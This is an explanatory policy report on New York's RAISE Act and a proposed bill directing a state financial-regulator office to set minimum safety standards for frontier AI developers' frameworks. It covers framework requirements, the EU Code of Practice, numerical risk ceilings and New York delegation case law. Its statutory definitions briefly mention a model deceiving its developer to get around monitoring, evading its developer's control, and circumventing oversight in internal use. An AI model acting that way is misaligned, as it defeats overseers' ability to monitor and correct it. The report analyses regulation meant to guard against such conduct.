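# Should an agency or the legislature set minimum safety standards for AI developers?

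## What would New York ask its financial regulator to do?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law regulating the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they handle the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. They must do what the document commits them to, but the Act contains no test of the document's quality.

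In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the Act's sponsors, introduced S10456, a one-page bill that would lead to such a test but does not contain one. It would direct an office inside the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, to write binding minimum standards. Legislators could instead write the standards into the law themselves. The choice depends a good deal on whether a banking regulator can learn enough about AI to set sensible standards, and on whether the AI industry would find the regulator or the legislature easier to influence.

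### Statutes, regulations and the department

A statute is a law passed by a legislature and signed by an executive, and only another statute can change it. In New York, the Senate and the Assembly must pass the same text before it goes to the governor. The RAISE Act has been through this process twice. When Governor Hochul signed the original version, after months of lobbying over its text, she and legislators had already agreed to amend it, but the amendment needed its own bill and took about three months to become law. The Assembly passed that bill on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

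A regulation, or rule, is a binding legal requirement that an agency writes. An agency can write rules only if a statute lets it, which is called a delegation, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond what the statute allows. In a typical example, the New York Department of Financial Services told state legislators that it had issued an emergency regulation to stop check-cashing fees from rising automatically each year with inflation, and had then worked out a new fee structure. It credited the new structure with saving New Yorkers more than $22 million in 2022 and 2023. The legislature did not have to vote on either step.

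DFS, which is run by a superintendent, supervises banks, insurers and virtual currency firms. Its ordinary interest in AI is how the technology might affect those firms. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported that DFS urged banks and insurers to keep up with cybersecurity threats and said the launch of powerful new AI models can call for a new risk assessment. Under the RAISE Act, as the law firm Alston & Bird pointed out, DFS now also has direct authority over large AI developers operating in New York, whether or not they have anything to do with finance.

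The Act calls the body in charge "the office", a unit of DFS that reports to the superintendent. Hochul calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and planned for it to oversee the state's digital technology laws more widely, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT is very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the arrival of its deputy director, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026. DFS divides the cost of administering the Act pro rata among large developers.

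### Whom the Act covers

The current statutory text comes from the amending law, New York State Senate bill S8828. Coverage depends first on the size of a company's models and then on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

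The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which probably includes any widely available model. It exempts universities in the state for their academic research, and it also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report any critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have a frontier AI framework and file a disclosure statement with DIGIT that includes who owns them. Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts, they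 must send it a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

### What a framework contains

The statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's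 shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information the model provides if anyone could have found it elsewhere in much the same form.

The framework must describe in detail how the developer:

1. works national standards, international standards and industry consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
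3. applies mitigations in response to those assessments;
4. reviews the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisits and updates the framework, and decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, against tampering and theft;
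8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. governs itself internally so that these processes actually happen;
10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

These items are topics that a developer must cover. The Act requires a developer to explain how it sets its danger thresholds but lets the developer choose them. Similarly, a company that planned to use outside evaluators only rarely could probably satisfy the fifth item by describing when it would use them.

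A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not need anyone's approval, even to weaken the framework. It may redact parts of the published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

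### Who enforces it

Most of the enforcement power is outside DFS. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. In November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead this work, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

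DIGIT mostly collects information. It opened its registration portal on November 10, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. It will receive the incident reports and the quarterly summaries, and must consider passing them on to the attorney general where appropriate. From January 2028 it must also produce an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act. The penalties it can impose itself, after notice and a hearing, are $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. A developer that stayed unregistered for a full year would owe $365,000 on top of those costs.

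DIGIT cannot itself penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, or reject a framework that it thinks is inadequate.

### How a weak framework can comply

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework under which its own staff test each model once, in the week before release, for the ability to help with biological weapons. The company counts a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a weapon without other help. When a model meets that definition, the company adds a warning to its terms of use and the head of product approves the release. The framework treats its other topics similarly, and the company follows all of it exactly.

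This company has complied with section 1421 of the Act by writing a framework on all ten matters, publishing it and following it. Suppose a competitor promises eight weeks of testing by outside experts for every model, but falls behind schedule and releases one model after six weeks of testing. The competitor is in breach, even though its tests were by far the more serious.

The attorney general does have some grounds to challenge bad frameworks. A framework that skips a required topic, or doesn't describe it "in detail", arguably doesn't comply with the Act. A company that claims a thin framework makes its models safe may be making a misleading statement, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither ground applies to a framework that is complete and honest but still poor.

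The example also suggests that developers have a reason to promise less, though it is hard to know how much this matters in practice. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", so the legal exposure from an ambitious promise is small. Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, because journalists, customers and competitors can compare companies' frameworks, and a company may not want to have the weakest one. But this works only if people read the frameworks closely and some of them can tell a good threshold from a bad one.

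Legislators were mainly trying to fix a shortage of information. They noted in their findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. An earlier version of the Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went further. It barred developers from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. When Hochul signed that version, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed amendments removed the deployment ban and brought the Act into line with California's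 frontier AI law. "Unreasonable risk" is about as vague as anything in the earlier version, but Hochul objected to the bill as a whole, so it is not certain that she had this clause in mind.

### The power DIGIT already has

DIGIT can already make some rules. Section 1429 (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) authorizes it to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Under the same section, DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to report information from after a critical safety incident, share plans and protocols, or send their frameworks to DIGIT. Sending frameworks to DIGIT could matter more than it seems, since the Act itself only requires developers to publish them, with any redactions, on a website.

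Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* contrasts New York's direct rulemaking power with California's law, which only lets a state department recommend updates to the statute's definitions.

DIGIT probably could not use section 1429 to set minimum standards without a new bill. The provision it would be implementing requires developers to describe their practices, publish the description and comply with it. A rule about how safe those practices must be would add a different kind of duty. Every example in section 1429 concerns the flow of information. The legislature had also just removed a substantive safety limit from the Act, so it is hard to argue that it meant an agency to restore one. There is a case for the other side. The power to implement the Act is general, the second sentence of section 1429 mentions safety as well as transparency, and a duty to describe how one mitigates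 catastrophic risk means little if any description satisfies it. Still, a developer would have good grounds to challenge a minimum standard set this way. The minimum-standards bill would remove most of this doubt by granting the power expressly.

### What the minimum-standards bill would add

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would add a new section 1430. Its central provision would require DIGIT to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 that make large developers' frameworks meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would have to follow the State Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out the steps for adopting a rule in New York. Section 1429 lets DIGIT make rules as needed, whereas section 1430 would oblige it to act, although the bill attaches no consequence to missing the deadline.

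Nearly everything of substance depends on the word "unreasonable", which the bill does not define. Catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable and material, so DIGIT would have to decide which material risks of mass death a developer may reasonably run. It would then have to work out what a framework must contain to keep a company from running the unreasonable ones. The bill does not list required tests, set a numerical limit on risk, or specify which of the ten framework matters need a standard.

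Under section 1430, DIGIT would write the criteria itself, whereas under another rulemaking power in the existing Act, it applies criteria set by the legislature. That power lets DIGIT allow developers to satisfy New York's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. DIGIT must first find that the federal standard is substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and that the federal standard's purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If those conditions stop holding, DIGIT must withdraw the permission.

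The bill would require DIGIT to consider industry best practices, national and international standards, and the laws and regulations of other states and jurisdictions, but DIGIT could decline to adopt any of them. While drafting, it would also have to seek feedback from academia, the Empire AI research institute, the attorney general, civil society, frontier model developers and foundation model developers. The Act uses "foundation model" for general-purpose models of any size, so the last group includes companies too small to be bound by the standards.

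Once the regulations exist, DIGIT would have to review them every year and make any updates it judged necessary to account for new scientific understanding, technical advances in frontier models, critical safety incidents or gaps in the rules.

The standards would apply to developers' frameworks and would affect models only through them. If DIGIT required every framework to provide for outside testing before release, each large developer would have to commit to that testing in its own framework. The existing duty to comply with the framework would then require the developer to run the tests. A developer that skipped them would face the attorney general's penalties under current law.

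It is less clear what would happen to a developer that refused to write the commitment in the first place, because the bill adds no penalty of its own. Most likely, a framework below the floor would not be a "compliant document", so the attorney general's existing powers would cover it. That depends on section 1430 counting as part of the RAISE Act. It probably would, because it would come directly after the Act's last section and it uses terms such as "the office" that have a meaning only there. The legislature could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill.

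### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law, and in its present form it almost certainly will not. Gounardes introduced it on May 15, 2026, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. It was still there in early June, when the Senate's page for the bill showed no companion in the Assembly. The Senate adjourned on June 5. *The real estate bills Albany passed, killed or kicked down the road* (Spivack, 2026) describes any bill that had not passed the Senate by then as "dead until next year". A sponsor would have to reintroduce this one in 2027 under a new number, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term and 2026 is the second year of the current term.

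A reintroduced bill would need a new deadline, or DIGIT would have to hurry. Gounardes's bill set a deadline of July 2028, a little over two years after its introduction. By then DIGIT would have had 18 months of incident reports and quarterly summaries to learn from. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. If a new bill followed the same calendar in 2027 and kept the July 2028 deadline, DIGIT would have about six months to consult, draft, propose and adopt the state's first standards of this kind.

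The subject is likely to return in some form. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reported in late November that Hochul planned to feature AI regulation prominently in her next annual address to the legislature. Other proposals will compete for attention, including a State Assembly bill on accrediting outside verifiers and the much broader RAISE Act 2.0. RAISE Act 2.0 was in the Senate Rules Committee at the start of November, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

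## What could a minimum standard require?

The minimum-standards bill would require DIGIT to define when a level of catastrophic risk becomes "unreasonable". Lawyers often call a risk unreasonable when a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that test, DIGIT would weigh a model's danger against the cost of making it safer, and perhaps against the model's benefits. The bill's wording would also allow DIGIT to set a limit on the acceptable chance of mass death, regardless of the benefits.

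DIGIT would also have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model or from each company. Under a limit per model, a company that releases ten models may run ten times the risk of a company that releases one. Under a limit per company, the total risk grows whenever a new company enters the market. DIGIT would need a baseline too, because a new model may add very little danger when anyone can already download an equally capable one for free, even if models of that kind are very dangerous.

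A court might think this is too much to leave to an agency. Even if the delegation stands, DIGIT would still need to turn its view of reasonable risk into an enforceable rule.

### Four kinds of standard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. A management-based rule applies to planning, and requires the company to study its own hazards and write procedures for controlling them. A technology-based rule applies while the company acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to the results, and leaves the method to the company. Rules at any stage can also be more or less precise, and a regulator can state a broad principle and leave companies to work out what it requires.

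The rules in this table are illustrations, written as things that every framework would have to commit a developer to doing.

| Kind of standard | Example for AI | What the regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | Require two employees to approve any access to unreleased model weights | Whether the measure is in place and works |
| Performance target | Keep the chance of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year | The probability itself, or something that closely tracks it |
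| Management process | Set danger thresholds in advance, test each model against them, and record who approved its release and why | Whether the company did these things, and did them competently |
| Broad principle | Keep catastrophic risk as low as reasonably practicable | Whether the company's whole approach is good enough, case by case |

Prescribed measures are usually the easiest to enforce. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said New York was exploring "kill switches" that would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency, according to *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026). An inspector could ask to see one work. But a switch helps only if someone notices the emergency in time, and it can't turn off a stolen copy of the model. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that companies have less reason to look for a better technology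 once the government has told them which one to use.

They argue that the choice between the first three kinds depends on two conditions. If the government can measure results cheaply, a performance standard will work, and companies can find the cheapest way to meet it. If companies resemble each other and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good method and require all of them to use it. They see a strong case for management-based rules where neither condition holds, because the companies then know much more than the regulator about controlling their own hazards.

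Frontier AI seems to be in this position. Developers are similar in that they all train very large general-purpose models, but their methods change too quickly for a prescribed technique to stay the best for long. Regulators also cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened.

American food regulation shows how a management-based rule can work. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify each point in production where they could control a hazard, set a limit for that point and monitor whether they stayed within it. Processors choose their own limits and don't need approval in advance. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take samples. A processor breaks the rule if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, so inspectors can find a violation even when the paperwork is in order. DIGIT's nearest equivalent to sampling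 would be a test of the model, which shows what testers managed to get out of it but may miss what a determined attacker could.

The RAISE Act is already a management-based law in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. It is stricter in some ways than a Massachusetts law they studied, which made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them follow or publish the plans. However, Massachusetts required a state-authorized planner to certify each plan, which New York does not. DIGIT's minimum standards would supply the criteria for an adequate plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that management-based rules can fail if the regulator cannot get companies to take the public interest seriously when they plan. Companies will then probably not carry out expensive plans in ways that help the public.

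In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for regulating frontier AI. They recommended starting mostly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. They argued that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They listed seven assumptions behind this advice, including that many safety practices were still at an early stage and that regulators were better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accepted that someone who rejected these assumptions might prefer more rules.

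The proposal by Schuett and colleagues depends on close oversight, but even under the bill DIGIT could not reject a framework. If the regulation required only that frameworks keep risk reasonable, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a particular framework failed to do so, without an agreed measure of reasonable risk. New York's minimum standard therefore probably needs to be more specific than the starting point Schuett and colleagues recommended, at least for practices on which experts now largely agree.

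### The ban in the original bill

New York's legislature has tried putting a broad principle directly into a statute. The final print of the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" where "doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required the developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deployment. The ban covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to others, with exceptions for developing and evaluating models.

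Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from certain crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. If a person used the model to do the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it.

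The bill required each developer to describe its own procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, but did not define "unreasonable". Developers also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could ask a court for an order against the developer as well as a penalty. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, but the final version did not.

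The ban would have covered some cases that minimum standards for frameworks might miss. For example, a developer with an excellent framework might follow every step but misread an ambiguous test result and release a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. That release could have violated the ban, but it might not violate section 1430, because the framework met the standards and the developer followed it.

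On the other hand, a developer would often have learned what the ban meant only when the attorney general sued. DIGIT would have to publish its standards in advance, so a careful company could know what to do. The original bill also required the written plan to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk. The rewrite dropped both this requirement and the ban. The minimum-standards bill would bring back something like the requirement for the plan, but not the ban on releasing the model.

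### The European Union's code

The most detailed existing model for such standards is European. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, explains one way of doing it. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a company through these steps before it releases a model:

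1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks that could come from its model, adds a set of risks that the Code specifies for everyone, and writes scenarios for how each could happen.
2. **Analyze them.** It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews. It then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behavior, and works out how the harm could unfold.
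3. **Estimate them.** It estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It may use numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough.
4. **Compare them with risk tiers.** The company's framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and justify why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable. The company must leave a safety margin for errors, for example in case its tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
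5. **Decide whether to proceed.** It may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The company must write all this up for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The company must also send the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

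In the terms of the table above, the Code is mostly a management process. It prescribes some measures but relies on broad words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" where a company's judgments are hardest. The company sets the tiers and makes the decision. The "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter automatically as the best methods improve, but it doesn't help much if those methods are poor.

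Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Lena says companies decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. As a criticism of the Code, this is a little too strong, because the Code does require signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk. But it does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and two companies could justify very different answers.

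Even the more procedural parts can be hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The report came out 15 months after the Code and includes a detailed checklist. If DIGIT wrote a process standard, it would probably have to keep explaining it in the same way.

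### The Code's legal effect

The AI Act is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, which the Commission has confirmed is adequate for this purpose. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Even for signatories, the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

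The duties in the Act began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

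The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company for refusing an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Code has therefore been enforced for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether it makes models safer.

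### Where a floor would bind

A minimum standard affects a company's behavior only when it requires something the company would not otherwise do. If DIGIT copied the European steps, many of the largest developers would have little to change on paper. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it would have more to do in New York unless the alternative measures it uses to satisfy the AI Act are already similar.

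A minimum standard that only added required headings would constrain companies even less. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a public-domain template framework based mainly on the Code and partly on elements common to companies' existing policies. The template includes example language and placeholder sections, so a company could adopt its headings in an afternoon.

The most important differences between companies are in what they write under the headings, such as how dangerous a model has to be before extra safeguards apply, how hard the testers try, and who can stop a release. These are hard to compare from the published documents because, as Martino Lena notes, companies rely partly on their own criteria and internal know-how. Two companies may both have a "high" tier for biological weapons but define it quite differently. DIGIT would probably have to start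 by asking every large developer for its thresholds in a common format.

The company described earlier tests its model once, in the week before release, and bases its danger threshold on complete novices. The European steps would stop it from leaving everything to the last week, because signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life. After release, the company would also normally have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

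The threshold would be harder to deal with, because nothing in the Code specifically rules out one based on novices. The company would have to justify it and add a safety margin, and the AI Office might well reject the justification. A New York standard would constrain the company much more if it set the threshold itself, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once a model gives substantial help to someone with an undergraduate degree in biology.

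### Could the standard be a number?

DIGIT could try to avoid arguments over words like "appropriate" by setting a numerical ceiling. As an illustration, suppose that each large developer may run a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that six developers each run exactly that risk for ten years. That makes 60 developer-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

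1 − (1 − 0.0001)^60 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%, which is 1 in 167.

The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed 0.6%, the sum of the 60 developers' separate chances, whether or not their failures are independent. If developers share a weakness, so that their failures tend to come together, that chance falls, although the chance of several catastrophes at once rises. Whether the ceiling applies to each developer or to each model matters much more. If it applied to each model, and every developer had five models in use, the total would be about 3%.

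Whether a 0.6% ceiling is reasonable depends on the size of the catastrophe. For an incident that kills 51 people, just above the Act's threshold, it allows about 0.3 expected deaths over the decade, which would be extremely strict. For one that kills a million people, it allows 6,000. A single ceiling for everything the Act calls catastrophic would treat these alike, so DIGIT would probably want a lower ceiling for larger disasters.

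A more basic problem is that nobody can yet check whether a developer is under the risk ceiling. A record without catastrophes is very weak evidence that it is. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per developer-year, a regulator would need about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. Six developers would take 5,000 years to accumulate them, and would have to keep their models and safeguards much the same throughout.

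Tests can show that a model helps with a dangerous task, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to cause one, what else they need, whether safeguards stop them, and how the model behaves in situations that nobody tested. A company can ask experts to estimate each of these and multiply the estimates. But small changes in several estimates can change the answer by a factor of a hundred, and the company has an interest in a lower figure. This is presumably part of why the Code accepts labels as well as numbers.

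DIGIT could instead set targets for things it can measure. Coglianese and Lazer allow a performance standard to use a proxy if it closely tracks the result the regulator cares about. One such rule might require a developer to give outside experts 500 hours with each new model, including a version without safeguards. If the experts found that the model could substantially help with a listed weapon, the developer could not release it until a separate team had tried for another 500 hours to get past the safeguards and failed. An inspector could verify every part of that rule. But nobody knows whether a model that passes carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and developers might train their models to do well on the specific tests.

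Requiring developers to disclose numerical estimates could still be useful. DIGIT could require each developer to break its estimate into parts, including how often it expects each safeguard to fail. DIGIT could then verify some of the parts, even though it could not verify the overall probability. If a developer expects a safeguard to fail once in ten years and it fails three times in one quarter, DIGIT would have good evidence, before any catastrophe, that the estimate is wrong.

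## How much may a legislature leave to an agency?

The New York constitution gives the state's lawmaking power to the Senate and the Assembly. The legislature can still let an agency write binding rules, even on very general instructions, as long as the agency does not make the basic policy choices itself. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, explained that limit in a 1987 case about smoking. A developer that wanted to overturn DIGIT's standards would probably start with that case.

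### Smoking and soda

State law gave New York's Public Health Council power to deal with any matter affecting public health. In February 1987 the council used it to ban smoking in many indoor public places, including schools, stores, banks and taxis. The legislature had restricted smoking in a few kinds of places in 1975, such as libraries and theaters. Legislators had introduced about 40 bills on the subject since then, and none had passed both houses.

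In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down the whole code. Judge Titone, writing for the majority, accepted that the statute was a valid delegation and that the code would protect nonsmokers. The trouble was that the council had used a general power to settle a political question. Four considerations led the court to this view:

1. **Trade-offs.** The council exempted bars, small restaurants and conventions, and offered waivers to businesses in financial hardship. None of these exceptions had a health reason. The council was weighing health against cost, and the legislature had given it no guidelines for doing so.
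2. **Legislative guidance.** The council wrote a complete set of rules "on a clean slate" instead of filling in the details of a policy that the legislature had chosen.
3. **Failed bills.** The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue, under vigorous lobbying. That did not entitle the council to decide it.
4. **Expertise.** The council needed no special knowledge of health to list the places where people could not smoke.

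No single one of these would have been enough.

In 2012 New York City's Board of Health barred restaurants and other food service establishments from selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 fluid ounces. The Court of Appeals struck down this rule too, in 2014. Judge Pigott wrote in *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce* that an agency may weigh costs and benefits, and that it would be irrational not to. But the board had chosen among public health, business profits and people's freedom to decide what to drink, and neither the state legislature nor the City Council had set any policy on sugary drinks.

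Pigott contrasted the soda limit with rules on lead paint, drinking water and window guards in high-rise apartments. An agency that writes those rules also chooses between safety and cost, but he thought the choices were easy because the rules protect people very directly, hardly interfere with their freedom, and rest on values that nearly everyone shares. Judge Read dissented, arguing that the board had held broad power over public health since the 19th century and that the majority was curtailing it.

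Agencies do win some of these cases. In 2016 the court upheld a state parks office's smoking ban, which covered seven small New York City parks and less than 5% of the state park system, according to New York Appellate Digest's *NYS Office of Parks, Recreation and Historic Preservation Did Not Exceed Its Authority*. The office was regulating land it already managed.

### Could DIGIT set a safety floor?

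DIGIT might try to set minimum standards under its existing general rulemaking power in section 1429, or the legislature might first pass the minimum-standards bill. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the existing power as "broad", which may be right. But the Public Health Council's power was broader, and a court still struck down its smoking code.

The trade-offs are hard in either case. DIGIT's best argument is that a safety floor resembles a rule on window guards, because hardly anyone disputes that preventing mass deaths is worth some cost to a few very large companies. A developer would reply that the link to safety is much less direct. Everyone can see how a guard stops a child from falling, but experts disagree about how much a given test lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and delaying a model may also delay useful medical research. Section 1429 would give DIGIT no instructions on how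 to weigh these considerations, while the bill would at least tell it to prevent "unreasonable" levels of risk. That is little guidance, but Titone listed several delegations that the court had upheld with no more, including one that referred to the "best interests of racing generally".

The two cases differ most on legislative guidance. Under the current Act, DIGIT would have to argue that a floor fills in the details of the ten topics that every framework must cover. It could cite the finding in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But the same sentence says the legislature intends to create more transparency, and findings impose no duties. The bill would fix most of this by making the floor the legislature's policy and leaving DIGIT to work out what the floor requires.

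The failed bills also count against DIGIT under the current Act. The legislature dropped its own ban on unreasonably risky models, and the minimum-standards bill has since stalled. If DIGIT adopted the same standards on its own, a developer could say that DIGIT was imposing what the legislature had declined to enact. DIGIT could answer that one bill introduced three weeks before the Senate adjourned is hardly comparable to 40 bills over a decade. If the bill passed, this objection would mostly disappear, although a developer might still argue that legislators had agreed only to delegate a question they could not settle.

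Expertise probably favors DIGIT under either law, because writing useful standards for testing AI models requires technical knowledge. DIGIT would have to show that it used such knowledge, and the consultation the bill requires would help by putting technical evidence on the record.

A court would probably strike down a floor set under section 1429 and uphold one set under the bill. DIGIT could still lose under the bill if it wrote the wrong kind of rule. Waivers for developers in financial difficulty, for example, would repeat the part of the smoking code that Titone criticized most. DIGIT should also write standards that can each stand without the others. The smoking code had a clause meant to save the rest if a court struck down one part, but the court refused to apply it because the council had designed the whole code as one balance.

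Under section 1429, DIGIT could usefully define how much detail the Act's phrase "in detail" requires, without setting a minimum safety standard. For example, it could require each developer to publish its danger thresholds in a common format, with the test results that would count as crossing them.

### How DFS's own rules have fared

The closest precedent is a challenge to DFS's own 2018 amendment of its rule on sales of life insurance and annuities, which are contracts that pay a regular income. The amendment required agents and brokers to act in the customer's "best interest" when recommending a product, and barred them from letting their own commission influence the recommendation. Insurance agents' groups sued, arguing that DFS had exceeded its power and that the rule was too vague to follow. A trial court upheld the rule, but in 2021 an appeals court unanimously struck it down as unconstitutionally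 vague.

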